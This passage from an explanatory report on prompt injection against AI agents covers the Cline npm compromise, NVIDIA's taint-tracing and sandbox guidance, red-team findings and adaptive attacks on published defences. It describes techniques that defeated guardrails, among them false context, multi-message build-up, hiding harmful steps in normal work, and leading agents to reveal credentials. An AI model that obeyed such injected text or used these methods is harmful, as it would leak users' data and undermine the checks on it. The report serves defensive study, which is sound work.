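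*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) adds strong evidence for that route. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from public archives. An unknown account had opened it on Cline's real repository on 28 January (UTC), and its title contained an injection closely resembling Khan's tests. This shows that somebody attempted the attack on Cline itself. Khan had not yet published his findings, but his test copy had been publicly visible. Bargury could not recover the program that the planted package would have downloaded, so the connection between the issue and the stolen token is probable but unproven.

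Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had probed a repository where another company invited such tests. The harmless change to Cline fits that explanation, but The Hacker News reported that the attacker's identity and purpose were unknown.

Researchers also disagreed about how serious the release was. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) lists the severity as low. Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker a lasting foothold because it runs in the background with wide access to the machine. But Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs said that installing OpenClaw did not start its background service, and he considered the overall impact low. Plate's assessment fits what this release did, but the same token would have let the attacker publish a version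 that stole credentials from every machine that installed it.

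## The proposed defences and how they have held up

Lynch and Harang base their defences on three principles. The first, "assume prompt injection", adapts an older security rule, "assume breach", under which a company designs its network as if an intruder were already inside. An agent's developer should likewise assume that an attacker controls the model's output, and work out what harm that output could do.

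The second principle is that an attacker can use anything the model can see. When an attacker's text and a company's confidential files are in the same context, the text can make the model copy the files into a link. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* gives the example of a chatbot that draws on internal documents and on a public forum, where an attacker has posted hidden instructions. The developer can have the model process the forum posts and the internal documents in separate calls. The hidden instructions may still manipulate the call that processes the forum posts, but that call contains nothing confidential to leak. The application must also avoid passing both results to a third call, which could expose the confidential material to the attacker's influence again.

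The third principle is "once tainted, always untrusted". Text from an outside source remains untrusted after a model has summarised or translated it, because an attacker's instructions may have survived in the new version or shaped it.

Lynch and Harang match each principle to a step of the universal antipattern:

| Step | Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input enters the system | Once tainted, always untrusted | Avoid untrusted sources, validate or sanitise the ones you need, and track their data through the system |
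| A component that an adversary can manipulate processes the input | If the model can see it, the attacker can use it | Keep sensitive data away from untrusted data for as long as possible, and put guardrails on inputs and outputs |
| A tool acts on the result | Assume prompt injection | Remove links from the model's output, limit what the web page can load, sandbox generated code away from sensitive data and network tools, and minimise autonomy |

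Some of these defences are stricter than what vendors were using. Copilot's filter removed only the external links it recognised. Lynch and Harang would remove every link the model writes and use only links from fixed sources. An application could do this by showing the answer as plain text and adding its own links, so it wouldn't depend on a filter to recognise unsafe ones.

They also advise developers to accept some risk of misinformation, and to reduce it by providing citations and educating users. Witts reported from the talk that "LLM-powered software is still software," and much of their other advice is ordinary application security, such as giving each component only the permissions it needs.

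### Taint tracing, with a web page and an email

Taint tracing puts the third principle into practice. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to check a supplier's website for new prices and email them to a colleague:

1. The request comes from the employee, so the execution starts out clean. The assistant could send an email now without further checks.
2. The assistant fetches the supplier's page. Anyone who can edit that page can now influence the model, so the software that runs the assistant marks the execution as tainted.
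3. The model writes a summary and fills in the recipient's address. Both count as untrusted, even if they look normal.
4. The model calls the email tool. This is a sensitive tool because it acts with the employee's authority, so the software either blocks it or asks the employee to approve the message.

The software doesn't need to detect whether the page contains an attack, so clever wording can't get past it. But the employee has to approve the email even when the page is harmless.

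At level 1, where the steps always run in the same order, the designer can sometimes avoid the problem. If the email only needs to tell the colleague that a price check is under way, the assistant can send it before fetching the page. At level 2, the model might choose between the supplier's website and the company's own price list. The designer can trace both branches and require approval only on the one that uses the website.

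A level 3 agent might read the page, save a note, work on something else, reopen the note and then decide to send an email. Because the agent runs in a loop, untrusted data can reach any later step. NVIDIA calls taint tracing at this level "almost intractable" in the general case but still recommends it where possible. If neither taint tracing nor sanitising the data is possible, NVIDIA's last resort is to require approval for every potentially sensitive tool.

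A crude version would still work at level 3. The software could set a single flag when the agent first reads something untrusted and never clear it, but that flag would soon apply to nearly everything the agent does. In the earlier illustration of an agent that chooses freely among five tools for ten steps, about 89% of the possible sequences include at least one web page. The problem is worse for coding agents. They constantly read other people's code and documentation, and their main tool runs commands, so almost every command would need the user's approval.

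### Why approval wears out

In January 2026, NVIDIA's red team warned in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that frequent approval requests can teach users to approve actions without reviewing them. Anthropic's figure of 97% approval among its coding agent's users is consistent with this. However, most commands that a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests.

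NVIDIA also opposes letting one approval cover later actions. A user might have a good reason to let the agent edit a file that runs at startup. If the software saves that approval, an attacker who later manipulates the agent can make it edit the same file without a new one.

On its own, this rule would produce even more prompts. NVIDIA tries to make them rare by sorting actions in advance. The agent can read and change most files in its workspace (its project folder) without asking. Company-wide rules that users can't override forbid the most dangerous actions. The user decides only on actions that neither the company's rules nor the sandbox already allow or forbid. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* (2026), which adapts the guidance for the university's developers, likewise reserves human review for unusual or risky actions.

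### Three mandatory controls

For the sandbox itself, the January guidance makes three controls mandatory:

1. Limits on outgoing network connections. Code in the sandbox can contact only approved destinations, which makes it much harder to send out stolen data or open a reverse shell.
2. No writes outside the workspace. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, for example when the user opens a terminal. An attacker who changes one can have code run later, outside the sandbox.
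3. No writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are. These files can contain instructions that the agent follows in later sessions, or commands that start outside the sandbox. Only the user should change them, by hand, and the agent shouldn't even be able to ask for permission.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the agent's own software can inspect a command only before it starts. Such a check would have missed the reverse shell that the package's setup script started in the pull-request attack on Cursor. PandasAI's code filter similarly missed what programs did once they were running. The operating system can apply the same limits to every process that a command starts, directly or indirectly.

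With the first control in place, the setup script would still have run, but its connection to the attacker's server should have failed. The third control should have stopped the malicious library in the Codex test from writing its AGENTS.md file, though not from delaying the program itself.

NVIDIA lists several remaining gaps. Many sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so an attacker could use a kernel flaw to escape. NVIDIA recommends a full virtual machine to prevent this. Code can also use any password or key in the sandbox, so NVIDIA prefers short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. The guidance does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA considers the user's responsibility, so an agent that follows all three controls can still write a security flaw into the project.

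### Six months of assessments

In July 2026 NVIDIA described what the red team had found in six months of testing agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Most of the agents were connected to a chat system. Those that the team could exploit typically had the same weaknesses:

- The agent had no access control. This was the most common failure. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but would respond to anyone authorised to use the internal network.
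- Its tools could run arbitrary code, which NVIDIA considers the risk with the highest impact.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords or keys stored in plain text.

None of the five concrete recommendations Lynch and Harang made in 2025 dealt with who may use an agent. Their examples mostly involved text planted for someone else's agent to find, but an attacker who can message an agent that holds a colleague's credentials doesn't need to plant anything.

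Malicious packages, which the team had used against Cursor, remained "extremely effective". Coding agents routinely install packages, so a second model that reviews their commands tends to allow the installation.

The defence the team met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The team routinely defeated both by giving the agent a false but plausible context, leading up to a request over several messages, or hiding the harmful step inside normal work.

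Network limits held up better. With these limits in place, the testers had to do everything through the agent and restart sessions when it began refusing requests, which made attacks slower and less reliable. The testers still obtained some credentials by getting the agent to reveal them in the chat.

NVIDIA does not report how many agents its team tested, how many it broke into, or how often a guardrail stopped an attack. The review is good evidence that these failures keep recurring, but it can't show how much each control reduces the risk. NVIDIA also gives no measurement to support its observation that newer models are harder to manipulate.

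### From guardrails to isolation

NVIDIA's emphasis has changed since the talk. In October 2025, it suggested testing agents with garak, a scanner for known weaknesses in LLMs, and hardening them with NeMo Guardrails, which screens a model's inputs and outputs. But it called restricting autonomy the safest approach and recommended isolated virtual machines for agents that work without human oversight. By July 2026, it had concluded that prompt-based guardrails, including models used as judges, "do not close any of these gaps". It listed eight controls in rough order of importance, with access control first and the use of recent models last. NeMo Guardrails wasn't among them, but NVIDIA named OpenShell, its software for running agents in isolation, as one way to build a sandbox.

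NVIDIA distributes all three tools, so it has an interest in people following its advice. However, the July findings reflect badly on a type of product that NVIDIA offers, and the company accepts Docker or a virtual machine as alternatives to OpenShell. Its interest probably affects which products it names more than which controls it recommends.

### Guardrails against a determined attacker

Outside NVIDIA, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with fixed collections of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence,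 using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

These are their automated results for some of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
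| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Also uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

With fixed attacks, the success rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

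Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors had access to the detectors' confidence scores. Many real attackers would have neither advantage. The results show that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, but an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often than these results suggest.

Models themselves have improved since then, at least against known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to public competitions. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, down from 6.5% for Fable 5. The best model from another company scored 9.2%, and most scored between 24% and 53%.

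Such figures can go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts. The same model scored 4.8% in the September results, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed some of the test conditions.

Anthropic, citing Nasr and colleagues, warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. It therefore also reports a harder test on coding tasks, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which check what a tool returns for signs of injection before the model acts on it. The probes cut the success rate to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios.

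Anthropic thinks this test favoured the attacker, who could practise on the same scenarios and try many times without getting caught. But Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and didn't adjust it for Fable 5.1, so a fully adaptive attacker might do better.

The same test suggests that the most capable model is not necessarily the safest. Without probes, Claude Sonnet 5 let through only 0.3% of attempts, far fewer than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

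The most encouraging result is for browser agents. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

### What each layer costs

Guardrails can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", because they are fairly easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, the probes prevented about 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Guardrails can also catch harm that a sandbox permits, such as an email assistant sending a confidential file to the wrong person through the approved mail server.

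They also make isolation more effective. In NVIDIA's assessments, network limits kept the testers from controlling the machine directly, so they had to keep persuading the model, and each refusal slowed them down. Anthropic combines its probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions, so an attacker has to get past both. This helps most when the two layers fail on different attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could still get through several guardrails combined.

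Guardrails help less when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's probes blocked most of the attempts that had succeeded without them, but only 13 of the 31 vulnerable scenarios stopped being vulnerable. An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes gets a thousand attempts. A stricter detector would stop more of these attempts but also block more legitimate text.

Isolation makes agents less useful in some ways. NVIDIA advises developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible, but acknowledges that developers choose them because one tool can do many jobs. Running an agent in a virtual machine adds some computing overhead, which NVIDIA considers modest compared with the cost of the model itself. Losing network access is a greater drawback, because a coding agent can't download a new library or look up current documentation. If the developer adds GitHub to the list of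 approved destinations, the agent can fetch the library, but it can also fetch an attacker's package from the same site. NVIDIA therefore recommends installing packages only from repositories that the company has checked.

Separating untrusted data from sensitive data is also difficult for an assistant like Copilot. An email from a customer is untrusted because an outsider wrote it, but it may contain confidential information. If an employee asks whether the customer's contract covers their complaint, the assistant has to read the email and the contract together.
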